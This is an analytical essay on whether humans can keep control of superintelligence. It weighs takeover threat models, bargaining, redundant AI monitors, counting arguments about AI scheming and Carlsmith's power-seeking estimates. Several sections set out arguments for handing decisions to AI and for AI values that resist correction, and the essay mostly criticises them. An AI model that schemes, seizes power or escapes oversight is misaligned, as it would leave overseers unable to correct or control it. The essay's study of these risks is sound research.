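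Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this problem by rejecting the idea of superintelligence, which they consider "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". They do not expect self-improving AI to lead to superintelligence, because improving a system's design does not remove the outside obstacles to building and using the system. They also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Superintelligence as defined here would be far better than people at persuasion, so if it were built, at least part of this prediction would be wrong.

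An essay in the online magazine Persuasion rejects the condition for different reasons. It compares intelligence to beauty or virtue, which we can judge but can't measure on a single scale, and argues that self-improvement, like almost every other process, eventually levels off. Neither point rules out superintelligence. A machine could do better than the best person at planning, research and every other kind of intellectual work without anyone combining the results into one score. Self-improvement probably would level off somewhere, but that could be below human ability or far above it.

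Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully prepare for factories but not for computers. In a footnote in the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and write that many limits on AI's power are, "and should be", outside the system. So their default already includes a good deal of political and engineering effort.

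*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is like earlier technologies. The criticism seems fair when applied to control, since slow arrival gives people time but doesn't show that the control problem is easy. Restricting a superintelligence's access could keep it harmless if people held it to narrow tasks and checked its output before acting on it. This argument depends on limiting the system's independence, so it gets weaker with each permission people add to make the system more useful.

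### Corporations and states

Grace tests the case for AI takeover by replacing the word "AI" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals that differ from what humanity as a whole would want. A company that pursues only revenue may be useful for a while and do blatant harm once it has enough influence, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right goals. Corporations also have abilities that no single person has. If the argument were sound, we should expect corporations to take control of the future from humans. Grace thinks the argument identifies real problems with corporations, but that people can keep those problems more or less under control, so the same reasoning is not enough to show that AI would take over.

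States are a harder case for the pessimist, because they have armies and police as well as greater abilities than any individual, yet many people have managed to vote governments out, sue them and limit their powers. But dictatorships have denied whole populations any say in how they live, and the East India Company, a corporation, ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. In each case some humans remained in charge, but most of the people affected were not among them.

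Defenders of the takeover argument can reply that corporations differ from AI because they are made up of people, aren't clever enough, or don't pursue their goals consistently. Grace anticipates these replies and says that any of them may be right, but that the original argument must then include the difference as a premise. This is a good objection to the simple claim that a more capable agent always gets its way.

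A superintelligence would differ greatly from a corporation. A corporation's employees can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. Its plans come from human minds, so a regulator or a rival can usually work them out. It makes decisions slowly, in meetings, and it needs people as staff and customers. A superintelligence that depended on human workers would share some of these weaknesses, but one that could maintain its own hardware might have none of them.

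Grace argues that whether AI systems could take over the world depends partly on how much thinking they do in total. She writes that they probably couldn't if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million present-day human civilisations. Between these extremes, she thinks much depends on how much of the thinking serves the systems' own goals and how quickly that amount grows. If AI did a tiny fraction of the world's thinking at first and most of it only after several decades, people would have long experience dealing with attempts to gain power. The comparison with corporations is therefore useful for the early stages but mostly fails once AI is far more capable than all humans together.

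She is also less optimistic than people sometimes assume. She wrote the post before reviewing the literature, as a list of gaps that somebody might be able to fill. She called existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but said she didn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She was arguing against near-certainty of disaster, so someone could accept her whole argument and still put the chance of losing control at 40%.

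### Bargaining, and many systems instead of one

A superintelligence that could take over might still have better ways to achieve its goals. Grace thinks that for nearly all human goals, trying to take over the universe would require an absurd amount of effort, much as Gallow thought getting a billion dollars would take him too much time. Anyone who argues that AI systems are different would have to show that takeover is so much easier for them that it becomes the best available plan instead of a laughable one. Systems with short-term goals would have even less reason to try.

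In many cases, stronger animals leave weaker ones alone. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys without attacking the young, which would be easy prey. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents, and the wolves protect the monkeys from other predators. People could probably exterminate jellyfish, but it's easier to swim somewhere else, and most people never think about plankton. Optimists infer that a superintelligence with aims different from ours would most likely cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us. They add that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as conflict, so ability alone is no reason to expect conflict.

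The examples show that a difference in power doesn't have to end in extermination, but not that the weaker side stays in control. Beekeepers look after bees and also decide where the hives go, and a pet cat may live very well without choosing anything important about its life. By the definitions used here, comfortable domestication by AI would be a loss of control. Being ignored isn't always safe either, since many rainforest species have died out because people wanted the land and ignored them.

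In a simple model of bargaining, much depends on the balance of power. Suppose an AI and humanity both want a resource worth 100 to each. Each side would lose 20 by fighting, and the AI would have a 60% chance of winning the resource. Fighting is then worth 40 to the AI (60 minus 20) and 20 to humanity (40 minus 20). Any deal that gives the AI between 40 and 80 leaves both sides better off than a fight, so humanity can expect to keep between 20 and 60.

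If the AI instead has a 99% chance of winning and fighting would cost it only 1, it will refuse anything below 98, so people can keep at most 2. (These numbers are also invented.) A deal is still better than a war, but only slightly better for the AI, and people no longer have much influence over the terms. An AI that was growing stronger would also have a reason to break earlier deals that were more generous to people, unless something other than human strength made it keep them.

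Law-abiding people have more or less contained violent ones for thousands of years, and optimists expect well-behaved AIs to do the same with rogue AIs, which people alone might be unable to stop. Spreading power among many systems also makes an attempt to seize it riskier, and Tarsney expected agents to pursue power less when doing so is riskier. History gives mixed support here, because the people who kept order at home sometimes conquered and enslaved people elsewhere. But this argument does not depend on AI staying weak, because the well-behaved AIs could become more capable along with the systems they watch.

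Using several monitoring systems to keep AI under control works only if they are different enough from one another. Suppose a dangerous plan succeeds only if five monitoring systems all let it through, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If their failures are independent, the plan succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If the five are copies of one model with the same flaw, it succeeds once in ten. If companies train their systems by similar methods on similar data, the success rate would be somewhere between the two.

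The systems must also protect human control specifically. Rival AIs might prevent any one of them from taking over and still settle the important questions among themselves, without giving people a say. For people to stay in charge, enough of the powerful systems would have to want that, or at least be willing to enforce rules that ensure it. With many systems, training doesn't have to succeed on every one, but it still has to succeed on a good many.

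## The case that the future can go well without human control

Like the pessimists, some people expect humans to lose control of superintelligence, but they think life could still go well, because a person can be healthy, rich and free to live as they like without having any say in how the world is run. Some of them only predict this future, while others recommend it and want people to hand the biggest decisions to AI once the systems are good enough.

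### Abundance, care and a small share

In a February 2026 podcast, Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, said he didn't think humans would be in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves, but he thought people could still try to give the machines the right values. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and credits Musk for facing the prospect of losing control.

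Musk said much the same in a July interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and he called "an age of amazing abundance" the most likely outcome. Asked whether he was sure humans would no longer be in control in ten years, he said human control was unlikely, since it is hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of us. When the interviewer reminded him of an earlier estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity, Musk replied that the risk was not zero, but he did not repeat the figure.

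The "most likely" outcome may have only a 40% chance, if several others share the remaining 60%. The chimpanzee comparison also fits poorly with the forecast of abundance, because chimpanzees are endangered and people have not brought them abundance. Musk needs a reason to think AI would treat us better than we treat chimpanzees.

His reason is that the AI would be curious. He wants to build a system that tries to understand the universe, and he expects it to find humans more interesting than rocks and to want to see where humanity goes. Mowshowitz replies that this isn't enough, because people would have to be more interesting than anything else the system could make with the same matter and energy. He adds that a system that valued interesting humans might alter us to make us more interesting. This objection seems right. An AI could be curious about people without being concerned for them,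 just as researchers study mice in experiments that harm them.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 building AI systems that care for people as a mother cares for her child. He said a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. The mother can't bear to hear her baby cry, so she feeds it. Hinton admitted he did not know how engineers could make a machine care about people in this way.

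But a baby, like a well-kept pet, has influence but not control, since its mother overrules it for its own good. The comparison also leaves out the relatives, doctors and courts who can step in when a mother neglects her child. Nobody, except perhaps another superintelligence, could step in against a superintelligence.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, claims that humans could receive less than 1% of the world's income and still live well. If world income rose a thousandfold, for example, 1% of it would be ten times what humans receive in total now.

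Luxembourg produces roughly a thousandth of the world's output, and its people are among the richest anywhere. But Germany invaded it in both world wars, and it was far too small to prevent this. People living on 1% of world income would depend on whoever controlled the other 99% to respect their property, and not to outbid them for land and other things whose supply can't easily grow. Barnett is right that a small share doesn't imply poor treatment, but it does leave people with few ways to respond if they are treated poorly.

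### Whether good treatment would last

Any of these futures will stay good only if the systems keep treating people well after people can no longer correct them. Hinton thinks a system that cared about people would want to keep caring, much as a mother would refuse a pill that stopped her loving her child. Pessimists argue that capable agents tend to preserve their present goals. If they do, as Gallow found, they will also tend to preserve kind ones.

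AI systems that preserve their values will also preserve any mistakes in them. Suppose training produced a system that cared slightly too much about people's safety and slightly too little about their freedom. It would protect that balance as firmly as its other values, and people could not adjust it. People would also need to know that the system's care was real before they gave up the power to check, so MIRI's warning about systems that act nice until they can take over applies here.

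Small failure rates add up here too, and nobody could repair the damage. If the systems' concern for people had a made-up 1% chance of failing each decade, perhaps because they built successors that lacked it, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 37%. With a tenth of that risk, it would be about 90%. An optimist can reasonably expect the risk to shrink as the systems get better at passing on their aims. Human governments go wrong far more often than this, but people have usually managed to replace a bad one eventually.

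Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objects to the idea that our only hope is for AI to find us worth keeping, since people could instead call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. A ban might prevent the situation Musk describes, but proposing one doesn't address how people would fare if that situation arose.

### The dispute of November 2026

Until recently, few people outside AI circles discussed giving up control on purpose. In November 2026, AI companies began to quarrel about it publicly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a New York Times conference that month that gradually handing society's future over to AI was a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said companies would have to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns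 of AI takeover*).

A few days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that people should not accept handing society over to AI. But he also said, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He thinks a future with more human agency is possible, but probably only if the industry leaves its "default path."

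On 25 November, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). In it, unnamed sources said that a common view inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was that humanity should surrender some decision-making to superintelligent AI. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humans will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

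Mills also cited public remarks by Amodei, who had said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Mills noted that he also said people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reprinted. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, efficiency would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

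He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He called his view on automating tasks mixed. Automation could save many lives, but he thought limits might be necessary where it threatened jobs too quickly, or where AI systems built their own successors without meaningful human supervision. He accused unnamed rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans, as Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (2026). Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its story.

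Amodei's post is good evidence of his stated position, but it doesn't establish what unnamed employees believe, and their reported views aren't company policy. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them welcome it. If he is right, this expectation is unlikely to be limited to one company.

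Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject handing government to AI, and their companies sell systems that do more and more work without people. Each company has commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Anthropic had held its initial public offering only the week before, and Mills reports that some AI leaders fear that talk of handing decisions to AI will add to a public backlash. The work the companies let their systems do is better evidence than the executives' statements about human agency.

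An AI that develops a cancer drug is clearly performing a task rather than governing, but the distinction is much less clear when an AI drafts a national budget. If no minister can judge the draft and parliament passes it unchanged every year, the AI is deciding how the country spends its money. Competition may push governments and companies to depend on AI in this way even if everyone in charge opposes it.

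The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws a distinction, which *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* repeats, between people letting AI systems make decisions and people letting AI systems become able to overpower them, trusting that they won't. All three executives reject handing over decisions, at least in government. But any company that released a superintelligence able to defeat human opposition would already have asked everyone to trust it not to overpower them.

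### Whether people should hand over

The fullest recent argument for this view is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a personal essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research group Forethought. The essay proposes that people eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, for three reasons: developers could make AI more honest and compassionate than evolution made us, superintelligent systems would understand hard problems better than we do, and they could keep up when events move too fast for any human committee.

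The essay's main argument concerns moral mistakes. Past societies kept slaves, tortured prisoners and launched needless wars, usually with little doubt that they were entitled to. It would be surprising if ours were the first without comparable blind spots. Future people might, for example, create enormous numbers of conscious digital minds and ignore their suffering. Advice from AI might not prevent this, because people often ignore moral advice that would require a sacrifice.

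Bentham's Bulldog wants no handover until there is strong evidence that the systems are not scheming. The systems should also have stable preferences, show skill at moral philosophy, remain willing to change their minds, and have proved themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company. These conditions are demanding enough that someone could accept the whole argument and still oppose any handover for decades.

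One of the conditions conflicts with Hinton's hope. Hinton needs the systems to keep caring about people, whereas Bentham's Bulldog wants their values to follow good moral reasoning wherever it leads. They might then conclude that human comfort is a poor use of resources. The essay suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AI systems manage the rest of the universe. Most people would probably find that generous, but they would again have to trust the systems to keep to it.

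Critics can object that good decisions alone don't make a government legitimate. The essay argues in response that voters already hand power to representatives, and that we don't think it an outrage to exclude children from voting. But voters can remove their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up. Legislatures also have long experience of delegating to agencies that know more about their fields than legislators do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* looks for lessons in administrative law, which governs those agencies. The agencies still answer to legislatures and courts, however, whereas a superintelligence might not answer to anyone.

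Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over superhuman AI to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, which would only make him play worse. The comparison works where everyone agrees on the aim, as in chess, but less well for choices about how to live. A patient may refuse an operation that her surgeon is sure would prolong her life, and most of us think the decision is hers even if the surgeon is right about the medicine.

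A veto also protects people if the systems turn out to have bad aims. Suppose the future is worth 100 if people hand over control to good systems, 0 if they hand it over to bad ones, and 80 if they keep it. Handing over then has the higher expected value only if the systems are more than 80% likely to be good. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without moral guidance, which is what he expects if people keep control, would be worth less than a hundredth of the best one. If keeping control is worth 1 instead of 80, handing over has the higher expected value even when the systems are 98% likely to be bad. He doesn't recommend that gamble, since he wants strong evidence first. But his case for eventually giving up control depends heavily on the guess that humans would waste almost all of the future's potential value, and on a moral view that counts vast numbers of possible future minds.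 Someone who expects people to do reasonably well on their own should demand much better evidence before handing over.

Opponents of handover also worry that nobody could undo it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that humans can lock in bad institutions too, and suggests a legal process for taking power back, something like a constitutional convention. He has a point about human institutions, but the risks are not equal. Humans who keep control can still hand it over later, but after that they can get it back only if the AI systems cooperate. A legal right to recall the systems would work best with well-meaning ones and would probably fail with the ones people most needed to remove.

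Well-meaning AI systems might return power without being asked. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers this likely enough that people should keep their decision-making institutions running in the meantime. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that this would be difficult, because people learn to judge hard decisions by making them. Officials who only reviewed an AI's proposals would slowly lose the skill, and their reviews might sound competent long after it had gone. If the systems performed well, no crisis would expose the loss, and paying people to practise governing would look like a waste of money.

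## How to set a prior without past cases

MIRI's research leaders and Belrose and Pope have seen much the same research, so much of the gap between their estimates of 90% and 1% probably comes from their priors. A prior is easy to find when there are past cases. For example, an insurer who knows only a new driver's age can start with the accident rate for drivers that age. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people have to get their prior some other way.

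### Counting the possibilities

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. For superintelligence, the result depends on how you list the possibilities. If the list is "humans stay in control" and "humans lose control", staying in control gets a probability of one half. If you split losing control into machines seizing power and people giving it away, staying in control gets one third. If you instead list three ways of staying in control (under one government, many governments or a world body) and one way of losing it, staying in control gets three quarters.

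Counting possible goals gives a far more pessimistic answer. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a superintelligence could have any of a billion goals, and only ten of them would leave people in charge. If we give each goal the same probability, the chance that people stay in charge is one in a hundred million. This is a counting argument, and MIRI's comparison with a lottery is a version of it.

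*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, uses an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to explain the trouble. The puzzle starts with an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. If someone draws a straight line across the circle at random, how likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If you pick the line's two ends at random on the circle, the answer is one third.
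- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is one half.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the line's midpoint, the answer is one quarter.

Each method treats something different as equally likely, and none is the correct one. Drawing a line "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it. According to the post, the same is true of drawing a goal "at random" from all possible goals.

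A commenter replied that friendly goals would get a tiny share on almost any sensible list. The post's author answered that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as clever as a mouse, perhaps hardly any would give it legs. But mice have legs, because evolution selected for them. The author thinks nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that selects as reliably for leaving people alive.

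Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a similar point in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Most possible ways of building an airliner leave at least one window open. With a hundred windows, there are about a million trillion trillion arrangements, and only one has every window shut. We still expect the windows to be shut, because we know something about the people who build airliners. Garfinkel accepts that counting designs may have some predictive power, but says we must also ask whether the process that makes the thing tends to produce harmless designs.

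Counting works when nothing pushes towards the rare outcome. For example, we can be sure that the coastlines of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy don't match ours, even though nobody has mapped them. But AI developers push towards the goals they want their systems to have, so the argument depends on how well they succeed.

### What training can produce

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a counting argument about scheming, which means pretending to share the developers' aims while planning to gain power. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued in a report that an AI system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, whereas only a few specific goals would make it behave well sincerely. On this argument, the systems that do well in training include "more" schemers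 than sincere systems. Carlsmith himself preferred a looser version, that scheming deserves real weight because there seem to be lots of ways to end up with a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A function here is a list of answers, one for every pair. The number of functions that get all 992 training problems right is about 430 million digits long, and almost none of those functions get even half of the other problems right. A counting argument therefore implies that the network will memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but such networks do learn to add.

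Networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for this kind of failure and got some that were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere. These bad networks were often very similar to the good ones that ordinary training finds. So a great many bad networks exist, and training usually avoids them.

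Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He thinks they should count the programs a network could run, or the settings of its internal numbers, because training selects among those. Many different programs can compute the same function. To use invented sizes, suppose a network can store 1,000 bits. A general rule for addition might take up 100 bits and leave 900 free to take any value, while a table of memorised answers might take up 600 and leave 400 free. There would then be 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to store the rule and only 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to store the table, so on this count we should expect networks to learn to add rather than memorise the answers.

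Hubinger's reply defeats the comparison with addition but does little to support the case for scheming. He said he would be happy to count over the actual settings of a neural network, but that we don't understand them well enough to do it effectively. A co-author of the essay answered that a count weighted by how training works would no longer use the principle of indifference. Both sides want to know what training tends to produce, and neither can work it out by counting.

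Another commenter raised a small experiment in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right, and it kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. Someone who had only counted the wrong lessons the agent could have drawn from those few games would not have expected such a small change to work.

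Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give scheming a probability of "perhaps 0.1% or less". One of their reasons, besides the failure of the counting argument, is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. But refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming, and 0.1% is a strong claim. The success of networks on new examples doesn't support it much either, because a capable schemer would also answer new examples correctly while it waited.

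Starting from a count doesn't have to lead to pessimism. In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one defender of counting gave a random superintelligent network almost no chance of being friendly, then raised the figure to perhaps 50% after allowing for training. The commenter said these were the first numbers that came to mind. Nearly all of the increase came from beliefs about training, so someone with different beliefs could start from the same count and end at 5% or 95%.

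### Borrowing a rate from other cases

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone draws a probability for a new case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for turning a short record into a probability. If something has happened k times in n cases, the chance that it happens next time is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before any cases are observed, every possible underlying rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This in effect adds two imaginary cases to the record, one in which the event happened and one in which it didn't, so a short run of good luck doesn't produce a probability of zero.

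Suppose people have introduced 50 major technologies, from the plough to the nuclear reactor, and have never lost control of their world to any of them, though they worried about many. Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 1/52, or about 2%, that they will lose control to the next one. This is the most natural way to defend the assumption that AI will turn out well unless someone shows otherwise.

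But ploughs and reactors don't make plans, and none of the 50 was better than people at strategy or persuasion. A pessimist would rather look at what happened when a more capable species or society met a less capable one. Here are some of the classes a person might use, with invented records throughout:

| Reference class | Times the weaker side, or the makers, lost control | Laplace's rule gives |
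|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 0 of 50 | 2% |
| Animals that people bred for their own use | 0 of 20 | 5% |
| Societies that met a much more powerful one | 12 of 20 | 59% |
| Species that competed with humans | 17 of 20 | 82% |
| Superintelligences | 0 of 0 | 50% |

Only the class in the last row fits exactly, and it contains no past cases. With no cases, the rule gives a probability of one half, the same as the principle of indifference.

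The other rows of the table simplify a messier history. Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of smallpox and local allies, neither of which had much to do with Spanish intelligence. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, and Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence while its neighbours became colonies. Whoever compiles the record has to decide whether capability means weapons, organisation or intelligence, because that determines whether each of these counts as a case of "more capable meets less capable".

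Comparing species has a similar problem. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument from humans and chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. If the class were all pairs of species in which one is more intelligent, the more intelligent species would rarely control the other, and we get the 82% only if every pair includes humans.

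Optimists can argue that the classes near the top of the table fit better because people will design superintelligence, as they bred sheepdogs and designed engines. But people have also lost control of capable agents they trained to serve them. The sultans of Egypt bought boys as slaves and trained them as elite soldiers, called Mamluks. The Mamluks killed the sultan in 1250 and ruled the country for more than two and a half centuries. A class of armies and palace guards would give a figure well above 5%.

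Combining the two classes still requires choosing how to weight them. A person who weights the technology class and the species class equally gets 42%, but one who gives technologies 80% of the weight gets 18%. Both use the same records, so the difference comes entirely from how much they think a superintelligence would resemble a tool.

Superintelligence would be like other technologies in that people would shape it, and like the species that defeated their competitors in that it would be the more capable party. No class with a long record has both features, so I would put little weight on any single rate from this table. The table does give some reason to doubt priors of 0.1% and 99.9%, because either would require near-certainty about which class is right.

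### Multiplying the steps

In his report, Carlsmith instead breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. The report is about what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand how having power over people would affect those plans.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
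|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
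| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%, as Carlsmith says, but this allows for the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If we assume that people can, we divide by 0.65 and get about 8%. If we also assume strong incentives to build them, we divide by 0.52 instead and get about 10%. A reader interested only in control can leave out the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but this makes little difference.

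In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can hardly explain the whole change. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, his earlier estimates for the other four would give just under 10%, although he also allows a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. If he left his estimates for the first two unchanged, his probability conditional on them rose to more than 19%.

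None of these figures is the probability that humans would lose control if superintelligence existed. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, while a superintelligence would greatly exceed them at nearly everything. The first two premises are also only that people could build APS systems and would have reason to, not that they do. Carlsmith excludes disasters after 2070 and cases in which people hand over power on purpose. He says his numbers would be higher if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems exist. Earlier experience could lower them, since he expects people to see smaller failures first and respond to some of them, much as nuclear accidents led the United States to build fewer reactors.

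### When an AI would have reason to seek power

The gap between an APS system and a superintelligence matters most for the fourth and fifth premises. In a later essay, Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work was too vague about why an AI would try to take power, and he sets out three groups of conditions for it to do so. First, the system has to act by making and carrying out plans, and the plans it considers have to include seizing power. Second, it has to care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain and use power. Third, seizing power has to look better to it, all things considered, than its best alternative.

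He illustrates the last condition with an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does, she'll have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

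Some invented numbers show how these factors combine. Suppose her job is worth 60 to her, escaping with the money is worth 100, and getting caught is worth 0. Her discomfort with lying and stealing subtracts 30 whether or not she is caught. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 20 (half of 100, minus 30), so she stays honest. If success were 99% likely, the theft would be worth 69 and she would steal. A pay rise that made the job worth 75 would keep her honest again. But if she also found a method that didn't feel like stealing, the theft would be worth 99, and she would steal despite the pay rise.

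Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI takeover rely heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence would have many ways to take over the world and would be almost sure to succeed. Such a system would have little reason to fear failure, and it could probably find a method that its scruples don't forbid. Even a slight preference for having power would then be enough for it to try. He finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent agent would end up in this position, especially if AI improves very quickly, but he thinks people may well be able to prevent that.

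Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the conditions on planning and caring about results more or less by default, because companies want systems that can run long projects. He is much less sure that the condition on incentives will be met, even for superintelligent agents. The prior therefore depends a good deal on how easily one thinks the system could take control. Garfinkel made a related objection, that the classic arguments often assume a single system becomes vastly more capable in one jump. He expects early warnings if progress is gradual, much as Agar did.

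### Whether multiplying understates the risk

Nate Soares of MIRI agrees that the risk is at least 5%, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he calls that number "much too low". He objects partly to Carlsmith's multiplying of probabilities, which treats catastrophe as requiring many steps to go wrong. Soares thinks it more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong.

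The number of steps has a large effect on the estimate, because people rarely give any step a probability near 100%. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps gets 26% overall. If they split each step in two and still give 80% to every one, they get 7%, though nothing about the world has changed. The same method can also make human control look unlikely. If staying in control requires five things to go right, and each has an 80% chance, the probability that people stay in control is only 33%.

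People also tend to forget what they would learn if the earlier steps came true. The estimate for Carlsmith's fifth premise assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. In that world, developers released dangerous systems despite any earlier warnings. Someone who imagines living there when estimating the fifth step may find 40% too low.

Carlsmith lists these problems and adds that his total is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. To check for bias, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he says, this is weak reassurance because he already had the first answer in mind. In a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he defends splitting the argument into premises because leaving a claim whole can hide how many things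 it requires. That seems right, since MIRI's 90% estimate also depends on several disputed claims all being true.

The total is also unstable. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Breaking the problem into steps is still more useful than counting goals or picking a reference class, because two people can find the step they disagree on and argue about it. But the probabilities are judgements, and multiplying them doesn't make them better founded.

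### Who has to prove what

Many people prefer to argue about the burden of proof. Optimists ask for evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, for instance, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no theory that data could prove wrong. Pessimists ask for evidence that superintelligence is safe. Either demand can settle the matter in advance if the standard is high enough, because nobody can prove that a machine which doesn't exist will always behave well, or demonstrate a takeover before one happens.

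In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody can foresee the effects of a change as large as AI. He called existential risk a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and warned that people who argue about it at length talk themselves into thinking they can predict it. He favoured going ahead with AI. The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month that Cowen had gone from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a huge alien starship approaching Earth, Alexander wrote, we would have no idea what would happen next, but we would not conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

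Alexander is right, and he put the risk at about 33%, so he wasn't claiming that uncertainty makes disaster certain either. People who decline to give a number still imply one through their choices. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* imagines a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anyone who would take the bet is acting as though disaster is less than certain, and changing the stakes would narrow down their probability further.

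But Cowen was also making a claim about what to do. He argued that a period of unusual calm was ending anyway, so refusing AI would not keep the world as it was. We can't judge that claim by the level of risk alone, because what to permit depends on the stakes as well as the probability.

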